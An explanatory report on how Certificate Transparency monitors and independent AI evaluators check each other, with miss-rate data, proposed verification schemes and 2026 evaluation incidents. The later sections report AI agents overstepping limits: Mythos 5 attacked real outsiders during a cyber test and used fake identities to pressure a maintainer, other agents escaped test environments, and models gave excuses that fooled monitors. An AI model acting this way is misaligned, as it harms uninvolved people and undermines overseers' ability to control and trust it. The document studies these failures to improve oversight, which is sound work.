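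Google and Cloudflare were both large companies that ran their own logs, and both cases involved test certificates. Google noticed within four days, but no one alerted Cloudflare for more than eighteen months. The difference was whether the owner was watching the right name and acted on what it saw. Neither owner learned of the problem from a third-party monitor's alert. Both cases are known only because someone eventually noticed, so they don't show how many bogus certificates remain unnoticed in the logs.

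### The cost of monitoring your own domain

An owner who doesn't want to rely on a third party can read the logs directly. Li and colleagues calculated that in the second half of 2018 this meant processing at least 5 million records a day, or about 28 GB, from the nine logs needed to cover Chrome's rules at the time. Reading all 50 working logs meant processing about 44 GB a day, on top of an existing 15 TB. They concluded that this was impractical for ordinary owners.

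The volume has grown since. In 2020, the 42 logs that Apple recognised grew by a combined 10.8 million or so records a day. In July 2026, a single log run by the CA Sectigo was growing by 428,477 entries an hour, according to Cloudflare's *Certificate Transparency for Sectigo 'Tiger2026h2'*. That is about 10.3 million a day, nearly as many as the 42 logs combined in 2020.

The task is somewhat easier than the storage figures suggest, because an owner who cares about one domain can check each entry and then discard it. Li and colleagues put the bandwidth needed to keep up with all 50 logs at only 5 megabits per second. The harder part, which the professional monitors also had trouble with, is probably keeping the software running every day, updating it when logs change, and noticing when it stops.

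### Which monitors still operate in 2026

The available monitors have changed since the study. Google discontinued its certificate search page in May 2022, so the monitor whose main bug the researchers helped find no longer exists in that form. Facebook's developer documentation describes a search interface and alerts, but it is unclear whether the service still runs.

Three of the five were clearly still in use in 2025 or 2026. One of them, crt.sh, has been unreliable. In December 2023, its operator, Sectigo, announced in *Data loss/corruption, but database recovery in progress* (2023) that it expected to need about a week to restore a damaged database. In December 2025, a participant in *Ongoing CT Logging Mistakes by CAs* (2025) linked to Cert Spotter's copy of a certificate because crt.sh had not yet processed it. *crt.sh PostgreSQL (5432) connection timeouts from multiple IPs* (2026)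 describes several days of connection trouble in April 2026, which Sectigo traced to a network configuration problem.

Users of the CA Let's Encrypt also discussed a large backlog at crt.sh in *Crt.sh not updating*, though the site had mostly caught up by the end of the discussion. In another thread, *Crt.sh seems down?*, a participant suggested that the forum's standard help form stop referring people to crt.sh because it was down so often. Sectigo announced a new database design in *Revamping crt.sh*, without giving a completion date.

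A domain owner who wants several monitors can still find them. Censys is still available, and the same forum users recommended it as an alternative. SSLMate monitors every log from which Apple or Chrome accepts certificates, and tells both companies if it has trouble reading one. Among newer or smaller services, Report URI monitors up to three domains for free, and *Add CertObserver to the list of monitors* (Meller, 2026) announced a service with free searches and paid monitoring.

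It is harder to find out how good they are. The more recent miss rates mentioned earlier, published by Sun and colleagues, predate the latest changes. More encouragingly, *Postcertificates for Revocation Transparency* (2022) reports that Censys usually picked up new certificates soon after they appeared in a log, with a median delay well within the time that logs have to publish an entry. However, the delay was measured only for certificates that Censys found, so the result doesn't cover those it missed.

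Monitors with different owners still depend on the same logs. On 8 August 2025, SSLMate lost access to four Google logs because Google's servers treated its downloads as suspicious automated traffic. *Unable to monitor Google Argon* (Ayer, 2025) reported that switching to a new internet address helped for only a couple of minutes. A filter like this could block several monitors at once, since they all have to download very large numbers of entries.

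Changes to the logs can have a similar effect. Let's Encrypt (2025) announced that it would stop adding certificates to its older logs on 30 November 2025 and shut them down on 28 February 2026, leaving only logs with a newer interface. Any monitor that did not support that interface by then would lose access to all of Let's Encrypt's logs. It might still find the same certificates in another operator's log, because browsers require SCTs from more than one operator, but it would have fewer chances.

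## Ways to check the monitors

An owner choosing a monitor in 2026 has little recent evidence of how many certificates each one misses. Sun and colleagues proposed a new role in CT, the watcher, which would provide this evidence by comparing results from several monitors. Other researchers have looked for ways to prove that a monitor has omitted certificates, so that the owner doesn't have to rely on a comparison.

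### Comparing the monitors' answers

A watcher goes through the same steps in every round, which in the trial meant every day:

1. It sends the same search to all the monitors at about the same time.
2. It pools everything the monitors have returned since it started, leaving out certificates that had expired by the day in question or had not yet reached a log.
3. It removes certificates that very few monitors returned, on the assumption that they don't match the search. What remains is the reference set.
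4. It compares each monitor's answer with the reference set and lists what is missing and what doesn't belong.

A "full" watcher also investigates why monitors miss certificates. A machine-learning model ranks 778 features of the certificates by how well they predict a miss, and a person turns the highest-ranking ones into hypotheses and tests them. For instance, if a search by hash finds a missed certificate but a search for its exact subdomain doesn't, the monitor has the certificate but probably indexed it wrongly.

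Sun and colleagues ran their watcher on six monitors for 52 days, from 25 January to 16 March 2020. They picked 4,000 domains at random from four popularity bands and dropped four that had too many certificates to search within a day. The other 3,996 had 964,050 unique certificates. The percentages below are calculated from their published counts.

| Monitor | Missing on at least one day | Missing every day |
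|---|---|---|
| crt.sh | 8.4% | 0% |
| Google | 9.9% | 2.1% |
| Censys | 21.4% | 0.3% |
| SSLMate | 32.2% | 0% |
| Entrust | 64.5% | 53.7% |
| Facebook | 65.7% | 39.9% |

The range of 8.4% to 65.7% comes from the first column, which counts a certificate as missed even if it was absent for only one day. For four of the six monitors, that column greatly overstates how often a certificate stayed hidden. All of crt.sh's misses were delays, and most of SSLMate's came from two days on which searches for ondemand.com and cisco.com failed with an error message. An error is much less dangerous than an incomplete answer that looks complete, because the user knows that something went wrong.

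Entrust and Facebook permanently hid large numbers of certificates, mostly for large domains. Entrust returned at most 5,000 certificates per search, and this limit accounted for 466,828 missing certificates from 22 domains. Facebook lost certificates when its results ran to several pages.

Sun and colleagues found 14 likely faults or design limits, some of which an attacker could have used. Censys failed to parse 2,895 of the 3,178 certificates whose domain names totalled more than 8,830 characters, so an attacker could have hidden a bogus name among many others. Some faults appeared in two monitors run by separate companies, which is one way for monitors' misses to overlap. Entrust missed all 1,428 certificates that mixed upper and lower case in the relevant names, and Censys missed 17 of the same certificates because some of its search fields were also case-sensitive. Entrust and Facebook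 both rejected searches for a domain under Russia's Cyrillic country ending.

A watcher can report a fault, but it can't make the operator fix it. Entrust never replied to the report it was sent. Facebook took almost ten months to deal with its paging error, and did so by capping results at 10,000. Its interface listed the oldest certificates first, including expired ones, so a search for microsoft.com then returned no valid certificates.

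Watching a single domain takes little time, data or money. One round took 163 seconds on average and downloaded 1.19 MB, and most of the monitors were free. Sun and colleagues suggest that domain owners or even website visitors could run the simple version, while regulators or the operators of faulty monitors could run the full one. Watching thousands of domains is harder. The trial needed special research access to Censys and several paid accounts, and the public prototype covers only crt.sh, Facebook and SSLMate.

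The prototype also checks only searches, although many owners rely on alerts. Sun and colleagues sketch an extension in which each alert carries a Bloom filter, a row of bits in which each certificate switches on a few. The watcher combines the filters from several other monitors. If a bit is on in the combined filter but off in the alert's filter, the monitor that sent the alert has missed a certificate. Commercial monitors could supply these filters without handing over the certificate data they sell. However, the comparison can miss an absent certificate if other certificates switch on the same bits, and a monitor that sends no alerts provides no filters to compare.

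### When only two monitors are right

The watcher in the trial discarded any certificate that only one or two of the six monitors had returned, because monitors sometimes return certificates that don't match the search. Only 665 certificates had so few votes:

- CAs had issued 570 of them in the last two days of the trial, so slower monitors had not had time to process them.
- One was valid for only a day.
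- Facebook alone returned 42, because it misread dates that fell in the hour that clocks skip when daylight saving time starts. The watcher identifies certificates partly by their dates, so it took these for different certificates.
- The other 52 were email certificates, which don't belong in a search for website certificates.

The rule exempts very new and very short-lived certificates, so the watcher discarded only the 94 from Facebook's error and the email group. It doesn't seem to have discarded any genuine website certificates.

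This is reassuring about ordinary certificates, but an attacker can choose one that most monitors mishandle. If crt.sh and SSLMate return a bogus certificate and the other four monitors miss it, the watcher counts two votes and drops the certificate from the reference set. It then reports crt.sh and SSLMate for returning something irrelevant, and reports no error for the four monitors that missed it.

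By late 2020, an attacker could have used a single certificate to exploit several of the faults that Sun and colleagues found. For a domain with tens of thousands of certificates, Entrust and Facebook returned only the oldest ones, and Google returned only those that came early in alphabetical order. The attacker could have requested a new certificate for a subdomain late in the alphabet and added thousands of characters of other names to it. Entrust, Facebook and Google would probably have left it out of their results, and Censys would probably have failed to parse it.

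Without the voting rule, only one monitor has to find a certificate for it to enter the reference set. With the rule, three do. If six monitors each miss 30% of certificates independently, the chance that none of them finds a given certificate is 0.3⁶, or about 0.07%. The chance that at most two find it is

0.3⁶ + 6 × 0.7 × 0.3⁵ + 15 × 0.7² × 0.3⁴ ≈ 0.070

or about 7%, nearly a hundred times as high. The real figure for ordinary certificates was far lower in the trial, partly because a monitor could cast its vote on any of the 52 days.

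The exceptions only postpone the problem. A new certificate is exempt until the slowest monitor should have processed it, which Sun and colleagues estimated at 34 days for Entrust. An owner reading the reference set would still see the bogus certificate during that time, but the watcher then removes it. Only certificates that expire before the slowest monitor is due to find them stay exempt for good.

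The watcher could settle the matter by reading the names in each certificate and checking it like any other positive finding. A vote seems the wrong way to do this, because checking the certificates would let one correct monitor outweigh five faulty ones. Entrust and Google returned only a summary of each certificate, so their results would take an extra step to check.

The threshold matters even more with fewer monitors. If someone ran the public prototype with its three monitors and kept the threshold at two, a certificate would need all three votes to enter the reference set. The watcher could then never detect a monitor that permanently missed a certificate, apart from the exempt ones. Sun and colleagues do say the threshold should depend on the number of monitors.

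### Proving that nothing is missing

A watcher can't detect a certificate that every monitor misses, even without taking a vote among them. Dahlberg and Pulls (2018), in *Verifiable Light-Weight Monitoring for Certificate Transparency Logs*, proposed a way for domain owners to check a single monitor's notice without comparing it with other monitors' notices.

For each batch of new certificates, the log would build a second, smaller Merkle tree, sorted by domain name with the parts reversed, so mail.example.com becomes com.example.mail and sits next to com.example. The log would sign this tree's root along with its usual tree head.

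Suppose a batch holds certificates for bakery.com, dentist.com, florist.com and zoo.com, whose entries have the hashes a, b, c and d. These combine into g, h and the root k as in the earlier example. To prove to the owner of example.com that there is nothing new, the monitor sends the entries for dentist.com and florist.com, plus the hashes a and d. The owner's software then does the following:

1. It hashes the dentist.com entry to get b, and hashes a with b to get g.
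2. It hashes the florist.com entry to get c, and hashes c with d to get h.
3. It hashes g with h and compares the result with the root k that the log signed.

If the two match, dentist.com and florist.com are neighbours in the tree. An entry for example.com would have to come between them, so the batch doesn't contain one. If the batch did contain certificates for example.com or its subdomains, they would all be next to each other. The monitor would have to send all of them and the neighbour at each end, because leaving any out would produce a different root.

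Subscribers would receive a notice for every update of the log, even when there is nothing to report. The log would also number its updates, so subscribers could spot a missing notice from a gap in the numbers. They could then tell a quiet week from a crashed monitor.

Dahlberg and Pulls tested this with batches like those of Google's Icarus log in 2017 and 2018. The proofs for a typical update were about 1 KB, compared with 32.6 MB for the full batch. One processor core could produce 288 million "nothing new" notices an hour. Building the sorted tree took about 0.4 seconds for a batch slightly larger than usual and about 10 seconds for the largest, which had 689,245 certificates. That batch was larger than the hourly growth of Sectigo's busy log in July 2026, so the computing time should still be manageable.

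The monitor that sends the notices no longer has to be honest, but the log could still leave a certificate out of the sorted tree. Anyone who downloads the batch can detect this by rebuilding the tree, and Dahlberg and Pulls assume that at least one honest monitor does. They also assume that readers gossip about tree heads. Otherwise the log could show different trees to different people, and the owner would have to trust it not to.

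The software that builds the tree also has to read names correctly. If it failed to convert WwW.eXaMpLe.cOm to lower case, it could put the entry in the wrong part of the tree, and the proof that example.com had no new certificates would still look valid. An honest monitor would catch the mistake only if its own software didn't have the same bug.

No log appears to offer these proofs. They depend on the second version of CT, and Treitz knew of no implementation that had adopted it by 2026. Newer designs have a similar aim. Transparency-Dev's *Verifiable Index* describes an experimental data structure that, like the index of a book, maps a search term, such as a domain, to positions in the log. Users can verify both the search results and how the index was built. Matsumoto, Viana da Silva and Simplicio Junior also built a search tool on verifiable data structures, because existing services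 sometimes return incomplete results.

### Receipts for certificates a monitor has seen

A complete notice still doesn't help if the monitor learns of a bogus certificate outside the logs and ignores it. This can happen in SCT auditing, where browsers send certificates directly to a monitor. Treitz extends the formal model of SCT auditing with signed receipts to make such a monitor accountable:

1. A browser sends a certificate to the monitor.
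2. The monitor signs a receipt that covers the certificate, the CA certificates behind it and the monitor's own identity, and returns the receipt to the browser.
3. The browser can refuse to continue without a receipt, so the monitor can't avoid responsibility by withholding one.
4. If the domain owner later finds out that the certificate is bogus, the browser forwards the receipt, and the owner can prove that the monitor had seen the certificate.

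With this addition, the automated proof succeeds even if CAs, logs and monitors may all be dishonest. But the receipt proves only that the monitor had the certificate. In the model, the owner asserts without proof that the monitor failed to react. An owner could make the same accusation after overlooking an alert, as Cloudflare's staff overlooked two reports about 1.1.1.1. To settle such disputes, owners would probably have to sign for the alerts they receive.

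Getting the receipt to the right person is also hard. The browser could send it to the website, but a browser that has just accepted a bogus certificate may be connected to the attacker. Finding the genuine server is the problem that certificates were supposed to solve. Treitz thinks it is more realistic for owners to pose as ordinary browser users and test their monitors at random. Real browsers would still have to require receipts, but they would not always have to forward them.

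Receipts provide evidence for blaming the monitor only after someone has found the bogus certificate by other means, so they do little to deter a monitor that expects nobody else to find it. Treitz cautions that the model doesn't represent a published proposal and that the details are not worked out. Nobody has measured the scheme's cost, and no browser or monitor uses it.

Domain owners can already run a simpler test of their alert service by ordering a certificate from a CA they don't normally use, leaving it off the list of legitimate certificates they gave the monitor, and seeing whether an alert arrives. The test shows only that the monitor can handle an ordinary certificate, but it would reveal whether the service has stopped working altogether.

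### Monitors that sign together

Monitors currently work independently of each other. Kong, James and colleagues, in *CTng*, a paper from 2026, proposed that they check the logs together and vouch for the result with a joint signature. The design assumes that at most f monitors are corrupt and requires at least 2f + 1 monitors in total. It works in periods of fixed length:

1. A CA submits a certificate to one log. At the end of the period, the log builds a new Merkle tree from that period's certificates and signs its root. The CA puts the inclusion proof into the final certificate, where it replaces the SCTs.
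2. The log sends the signed root and the new certificates to all the monitors. The monitors forward the root to each other and wait to see whether a conflicting one turns up.
3. A monitor that has all the certificates and has seen no conflict contributes its share of the joint signature. The signature is complete when f + 1 monitors have contributed.
4. Browsers download the jointly signed roots once per period. They accept a certificate only if its inclusion proof leads to one of these roots.

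The number 2f + 1 follows from two requirements. The f corrupt monitors must not be able to complete a signature on their own, so a signature needs f + 1 shares. The honest monitors must be able to complete one without the corrupt ones, so there must be at least f + 1 honest monitors and at least 2f + 1 monitors in total. With f = 8, for instance, there must be at least 17 monitors, and any nine that sign include at least one honest monitor.

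That honest monitor has checked the certificates against the root and shares them with the others on request, so a log can't get browsers to accept a certificate that it hides from the honest monitors. Browsers don't have to trust the monitor they download the roots from, because it can't forge the joint signature. The worst it can do is fail to respond, and then the browser tries another. The browser does all the checking on the user's device, so nobody learns which websites the user visits.

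The guarantee doesn't clearly extend to domain owners. Kong and colleagues list a monitor's failure to report a certificate among the attacks that CTng addresses, and the joint signature ensures that honest monitors receive every certificate that browsers accept. But the design has no separate check on whether a monitor alerts its subscribers. An owner who subscribes only to a corrupt monitor might still get no alert. To be sure of one, the owner would have to subscribe to f + 1 monitors, or nine if f = 8, and the honest ones would need working alert services.

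In tests with 32 monitors, eight logs and 400,000 new certificates an hour, all honest monitors had the signed roots within about 33 seconds when f was 3. Raising f to 8 increased this to 67 seconds, or about 35 with a more efficient way of distributing the data. Browsers would download about 249 KB a day, including information on which certificates CAs have revoked. Issuing a certificate would take longer than it does now, because the CA would have to wait for the end of the period. With periods of ten minutes, it could take slightly more than 20 minutes for every browser to accept a new certificate.

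These results come from virtual machines and made-up certificates, and Kong and colleagues leave a full formal proof of security to future work. They designed CTng to run alongside the existing system during a transition, but CAs, logs, monitors and browsers would all have to change. So far, CTng exists only as a prototype.

### Who checks the watchers?

Sun and colleagues acknowledge that a watcher could also be dishonest, either inventing faults or failing to report real ones. They expect redundancy to solve the problem of unreported faults, since at least one of the many watchers on the internet should report a faulty monitor. This applies CT's argument about monitors to the watchers, and it has the same weakness. If all the watchers run the same public code with the same voting rule, they will all discard the same bogus certificate. Adding another layer to check the watchers would require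 the same argument.

Invented faults are less of a problem because most software bugs are repeatable. If a watcher claims that Entrust can't find names in mixed case, anyone can check by running the search. But a malicious monitor might give one owner an incomplete answer and then return to normal, so nobody could repeat the result. In that case, Sun and colleagues would want reports from several watchers and confirmation by hand.

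Signed answers would provide better evidence. Suppose a monitor signed a statement on Tuesday that it had listed every certificate for example.com in a certain log. If someone then produced a certificate for example.com missing from that list, along with the log's proof that it was there on Monday, the monitor's statement would be false. Nobody would have to trust the person who produced the evidence, so that person wouldn't need a checker too. Similarly, the sorted trees of Dahlberg and Pulls let a domain owner verify a notice from a monitor they distrust.

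Some misconduct leaves no such evidence. In CTng, if a log signs two conflicting roots for the same period, the roots prove that it cheated. But if a log sends nothing, a monitor can only report that nothing arrived, and the log's operator can reply that the monitor is lying. CTng resolves this by counting how many monitors sign the accusation. If f + 1 monitors sign and no more than f are corrupt, at least one signer must be honest.

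The regress stops here only because Kong and colleagues assume a limit on the number of corrupt monitors. Dahlberg and Pulls make a weaker assumption of the same kind, since they need just one honest monitor to check the sorted trees. Neither assumption can be proved cryptographically. Kong and colleagues set f to 3 in most of their tests because this is slightly more than the single faulty log that browsers' two-SCT rule is meant to tolerate, not because of data on how often monitors fail.

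They count 13 organisations that run monitors today. If all of them took part in CTng, f could be at most 6, so the guarantee would fail if an attacker controlled seven. Breaking into seven separately may seem unlikely, but if seven ran the same software, a single security flaw in it would be enough.

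## How independent AI evaluators are and what one failure can cause

Anyone can start a CT monitor, but an evaluator who wants to test an AI model before its release needs the developer's consent. According to Brundage and colleagues, developers usually grant access to non-public information through individual contracts whose terms outsiders rarely see. Developers can also strongly influence when an assessment takes place, what it covers and whether anyone publishes it. A second evaluator is therefore a weaker safeguard than a second monitor, because the same company may have chosen both evaluators and given them the same information.

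### Who tested the leading models in 2026

In September 2026, Anthropic released one model as Claude Fable 5.1 for general use and as Claude Mythos 5.1, with looser safeguards, for vetted users. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) had tested the previous model, Mythos 5. *Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing* (Ticong, 2026) cites a Financial Times report that Anthropic declined to let AISI test Mythos 5.1 before release.

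The reason is unclear. A few weeks earlier, AISI had reported that Mythos 5 acted against real people during a test, but nothing public connects the two events. Anthropic was limiting Mythos 5.1 to selected US organisations at the time, but Ticong points out that AISI had tested Mythos 5 under a similar restriction. AISI evidently got access later, because a study it published in October includes results for Mythos 5.1, but by then it was too late to change the safeguards before launch.

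METR tested the model, and Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for the two versions cites METR's findings as consistent with Anthropic's view that the model remains well below Anthropic's researchers and engineers in automated AI research. METR is the only outside evaluator named in the summary's paragraph on the most serious risks. The same paragraph presents the conclusion about chemical and biological weapons as Anthropic's own judgement, held "with some uncertainty".

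METR (2026) also examined the next model, Mythos 5.2, for its ability to do AI research. Before OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra, AISI tested whether the model would attack targets outside its assigned task (AISI, *GPT-6 Astra performs unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations*, 2026).

| Model | Outside evaluator | What it examined before release |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5.1 | METR | Automated AI research |
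| Claude Mythos 5.2 | METR | Automated AI research |
| GPT-6 Astra | AISI | Unsanctioned actions during cybersecurity tests |

These are minimum numbers, since system cards are often vague about outside testers. But these documents don't show two outside evaluators covering the same risk in the same model. If each risk in each model really had only one outside evaluator, the redundancy argument doesn't apply, because METR can't make up for something AISI missed if only AISI examined the model for that risk.

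### What the developer decides

METR's test of Mythos 5.2 is an example of a fairly open arrangement. METR worked without pay and accessed the model through an API, the interface that ordinary software uses to send requests to it. Anthropic also answered a questionnaire and made a researcher available for an interview. METR drafted the summary for the system card, Anthropic could review and edit it, and METR approved the final text.

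METR disclosed all this at the top of its page, so readers can take it into account. METR concluded that Mythos 5.2 was a substantial step above Fable 5.1 on tasks with verifiable results, but was unlikely to fully automate AI research. The first conclusion rested mainly on the model's performance on one programming task and on what Anthropic had told METR. A second evaluator given the same answers by Anthropic would have repeated any mistake in them.

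METR dated these observations 23 September. It later published a broader assessment of AI research at Anthropic, for which it had much more internal information, and it refers readers to that assessment for its fuller view. An evaluator's knowledge of a company can therefore change greatly within a few weeks, depending on what the company shares.

Terms can be much tighter. In 2026, OpenAI's agents escaped a testing environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. Goyal, Cen and Ho (2026), in *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?*, describe the only outside investigation:

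- Three researchers worked at OpenAI's offices for six days.
- They could look into seven questions agreed in advance.
- They could not query the main model involved.
- OpenAI could remove any non-public information from their report.

Anthropic gave METR considerably more access after its own models gained unauthorised access to outside systems. It agreed to an eight-week investigation that the two could extend, with access to transcripts from outside the period of the incidents and to employees who were free to share confidential information. It is hard to imagine a CT log operator negotiating terms like these, because letting one monitor read for six days and another for eight weeks, and then editing the first one's report, would defeat the purpose of the log.

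### What evaluators have in common

AI evaluation is a small field, and its organisations are connected. AISI's publications list shows that it recruited leaders from Google DeepMind, paid the research group Epoch AI for a study of AI researchers' forecasts, and published research with Irregular. After the July incident, it asked METR for an independent review. None of this is improper, and an institute that refused to hire from AI companies would struggle to find experts. But people who trained in the same few places may well look for the same dangers and miss the same ones. Brundage and colleagues want evaluators to disclose financial ties and people to wait before moving between developers and evaluators.

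Evaluators also share software. AISI released its testing platform, Inspect, for anyone to use. It tested GPT-6 Astra with Petri, a tool that Anthropic originally released, in which AI models simulate the outside world. This kept the test safe because none of the model's actions reached a real computer. However, AISI later left GPT-6 Astra out of part of another study because the model showed too much awareness of being in a simulation for the results to be reliable. Any evaluator using the same simulator would probably have had the same problem.

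Evaluators also commonly depend on AI models to read and grade the output of other models, because there is too much material for people to read it all. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes a search of about 481 million transcripts for cases in which Claude had reached the internet without permission. A first scan picked out 9.2 million, and Claude itself reviewed those.

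Graders of this kind can fail in the same way wherever they are used. A model may give a false but plausible excuse for its actions, and the grader may accept it. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) cites Anthropic's finding that its own monitoring system would probably not have flagged Mythos 5 in one of these incidents, because the model's faulty reasoning seemed to justify what it did. Five evaluators who rely on the same grading model would all have this weakness, even if they never spoke to each other.

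The incidents also had a common cause. All four that Anthropic found happened in cybersecurity tests built by the same outside partner. Claude was told in its instructions that it was in a simulation without internet access, but a misconfiguration had connected it to the real internet. The earliest incident dates from January 2026, but Anthropic identified it only in August. Its first search, of roughly 141,000 transcripts, had missed it. The gap came to light while staff were collecting transcripts for METR's outside review.

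### Two benchmarks that many people relied on

A benchmark is a fixed set of problems with a method of scoring the answers. It lets different people test models in the same way, so an error in it affects everyone who uses it.

SWE-bench Verified consists of 500 real software problems. A model writes a change to the code, and automated tests check whether the change solves the problem. OpenAI released it in 2024, after human reviewers removed problems that seemed faulty. It became one of the most widely quoted measures of AI programming ability.

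In February 2026, OpenAI said the benchmark had lost its value. It had audited 138 of the problems, chosen because models often failed them, and found that many of the tests rejected correct solutions. Some tests, for example, accepted only code written in a particular way that the problem description did not specify. OpenAI also found signs that models had been trained on some of the problems.

Since OpenAI picked problems that models struggled with, its sample has a higher share of bad tests than the whole set. Bad tests make a model look less capable than it is, while problems it has already seen make it look more capable. Several evaluators could run the benchmark and compare results without detecting either fault. A correct solution that fails a bad test for one evaluator also fails it for the others, so their matching results look like confirmation of the score.

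Rejecting a correct solution is mostly a nuisance when testing programming ability, but in a test for dangerous abilities it would amount to a missed finding. The closest parallel among log monitors is the precertificate bug at Google, but that bug was in one company's software, and other monitors could still find the certificates. With SWE-bench Verified, the fault was in the measure that everyone used, and exposing it required examining the tests themselves.

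The dispute over the FrontierMath benchmark was about who had paid for it and who had seen its problems and solutions. Epoch AI had asked mathematicians to write very hard, unpublished problems, and presented the benchmark in November 2024. In December, OpenAI announced that its model o3 had scored far higher than any earlier model. Epoch AI then disclosed that OpenAI had funded the benchmark. In January 2025, critics complained that many of the mathematicians had not known about the funding when they contributed, and that OpenAI had access to most of the problems and solutions.

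Tamay Besiroglu replied for Epoch AI that it had made a mistake and should have been more transparent. He said the contract had prevented it from disclosing the partnership until around the launch of o3, and that it should have bargained harder for the right to tell its contributors. He also said that OpenAI had agreed verbally not to train on the problems, and that Epoch AI was withholding a separate set from OpenAI so that it could verify results independently.

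There is no public evidence that OpenAI broke the agreement. But outsiders were relying on a verbal promise from the company whose model was being tested, and for a time they didn't know it. The separate set is a better safeguard because Epoch AI can use it without trusting OpenAI. A much worse result for o3 on those problems than on the others would have been a warning sign.

### How far evaluators agree

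The closest AI equivalent of Li and colleagues' comparison of five monitors would be several institutes testing the same model separately and then comparing their results.

Government institutes have tested models together since 2024. Britain's AISI and its American counterpart tested an upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet that November and OpenAI's o1 in December. An international exercise in July 2025 tested AI agents in areas including leaks of sensitive information, fraud and cybersecurity. In July 2026, the British and American institutes jointly assessed the Chinese model Kimi K3 and concluded that it trailed the leading closed American models in cyber capability.

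AISI's announcements present shared conclusions and lessons about method. There seems to be no published figure for how often two institutes disagree when each tests the same model without seeing the other's work. Joint testing may hide such disagreements, because two teams that plan a test together will probably settle their differences before they publish. Such tests are useful for improving methods, but they don't produce two independent results.

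Institutes could get at least a rough estimate from the kind of finding that anyone can check. Suppose two teams separately look for ways around a model's safeguards. The first finds 20 that work, the second finds 15, and 5 are the same. The second team found 5 of the first team's 20, or a quarter. If it finds a quarter of everything, its 15 findings imply a total of

15 / (5/20) = 60

Together the teams found 30 different ways around the safeguards, so about 30 of the estimated 60 would remain. Biologists use the same method to estimate animal populations. The method assumes that the teams' findings are independent. If both teams rely on the same tools and published techniques, their findings will overlap more than chance would predict, and the true total will tend to be higher than 60.

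### The July 2026 incident at AISI

A log monitor can hardly damage anything by reading public data. But testing an AI agent involves letting it act, and the evaluator has to make sure that the agent's actions don't affect anything outside the test.

In July 2026, AISI ran a cybersecurity exercise 122 times with seven models. The models had to move through a simulated network, for example to find protected data. AISI gave them internet access because a human attacker would have it, and switched off the developers' misuse filters to measure the most the models could do. Both choices were common practice.

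In 10 of the runs, models took actions against real people and organisations that had nothing to do with the exercise. AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) lists 19 such actions, 17 by Mythos 5 and 2 by OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. In the most serious case, Mythos 5 tried to get malicious code into a real open-source project and used fake identities to pressure the maintainer, who refused the code.

The behaviour began on 25 July. On 28 July, AISI's security team noticed unusual data leaving a test system, and within an hour the institute had stopped all the runs. It found no evidence of real-world harm, but acknowledged that in several cases harm was only narrowly avoided, and that this depended on the vigilance of people outside AISI who had not agreed to take part in a test.

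According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), 9 of the 43 runs with Mythos 5, about one in five, were affected. That rate is far too high to call a freak event, but it comes from one exercise with unusual settings.

AISI named several of its own mistakes. In some runs it had set up the task wrongly, so the agent believed there was no solution within the permitted scope. It had no monitoring designed to follow the exercise as it ran. It had also judged open internet access an acceptable risk with earlier models and had not reconsidered quickly enough as models became more capable. The faulty setup is only part of the explanation, since in some runs the agent had the instructions it needed and still went outside the permitted scope.

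Mythos 5 had described its targets as simulated. To find out whether an honest misunderstanding was to blame, Järviniemi and colleagues recreated the situation in a simulator with no internet access:

1. They took the original run at the point just before the attack and had the model's work so far condensed into a summary, as happens routinely in long tasks.
2. They added up to 16 pieces of information to the summary, which suggested or stated that the maintainer was a real person with no connection to the exercise.
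3. They let the model continue from the edited summary.
4. Separately, they asked the model whether an attack would be within scope and whether it would harm anyone.

After about four additions, Mythos 5 answered more often than not that the attack was harmful and out of scope. But when it continued the task, it attacked in every sample, even with all 16 additions. When the researchers also added a section telling it not to attack, it still attacked in 3 of 25 samples. Five other models, from Anthropic and OpenAI, also frequently attacked in situations where they said, when asked, that attacking would harm real people.

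A misunderstanding therefore can't be the whole explanation, so evaluators can't rely on the model's judgement to keep a test within bounds, or on asking it beforehand what it would do. In *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident*, AISI (2026) accordingly calls for test environments that prevent harm whether or not the model behaves as expected. AISI now requires a specific justification for internet access in its cyber exercises and has been introducing monitoring that can block actions as they happen.

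Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) notes that AISI had given the model internet access on purpose in this case, while the partner that built the earlier tests had done so by accident. Stricter policies would address the first problem, and better configuration checks would address the second. Having more evaluators run similar tests would have solved neither problem and would have created more tests that could go wrong.

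The consequences spread beyond AISI. Ticong reports that Anthropic paused some external cybersecurity evaluations while it tightened containment and monitoring. One evaluator's mistake can therefore keep others from testing, whereas a failure at crt.sh doesn't stop Censys from reading the logs.

The incident also produced valuable evidence. In September, Anthropic raised its estimate of the risk of catastrophic harm from misaligned models from "very low" to "low", saying the recent incidents had made it less certain. AISI's exercise revealed behaviour that a more restricted test might have missed, although a simulation could have shown much of it without involving strangers.

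### Why more evaluators can mean more risk

Even if a test causes no accident, an evaluator can do harm by wrongly clearing a model. The developer may then release it to millions of people who have never heard of the evaluator. By contrast, a monitor that misses a certificate for example.com mostly endangers one website and its visitors.

False alarms are also harder to settle in AI evaluation than in CT, where domain owners can check their own records. If an evaluator reports that a model could help someone build a biological weapon, specialists may need weeks to check the claim, and the full evidence may be too dangerous to publish. If the report is wrong, the developer may delay a harmless product in the meantime or trust the next warning less.

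Evaluators can also leak secrets. Depending on the terms, they may hold unreleased models, versions without safeguards, or details of how to bypass safeguards. Even the transcripts of the July incident were sensitive enough that AISI and Anthropic agreed to let only a small number of researchers at each organisation read the full versions, while a larger group worked with redacted ones.

These failures respond differently to numbers. As with monitors, each additional evaluator makes it less likely that a danger goes unnoticed. But one leak is enough to expose a secret, and one badly contained test is enough to harm someone, so each additional evaluator adds to the risk. If each of n evaluators causes a leak or an accident with probability r, independently of the others, the chance of at least one is

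1 − (1 − r)^n

The table compares the effects using made-up rates. As in the earlier example with monitors, each evaluator has a 30% chance of missing a problem, and evaluators fail independently. Each evaluator also has a 5% chance of raising a false alarm and a 2% chance of causing a leak or an accident.

| Evaluators | All miss the danger | At least one false alarm | At least one leak or accident |
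|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30% | 5% | 2% |
| 3 | 2.7% | 14.3% | 5.9% |
| 5 | 0.24% | 22.6% | 9.6% |
| 10 | 0.0006% | 40.1% | 18.3% |

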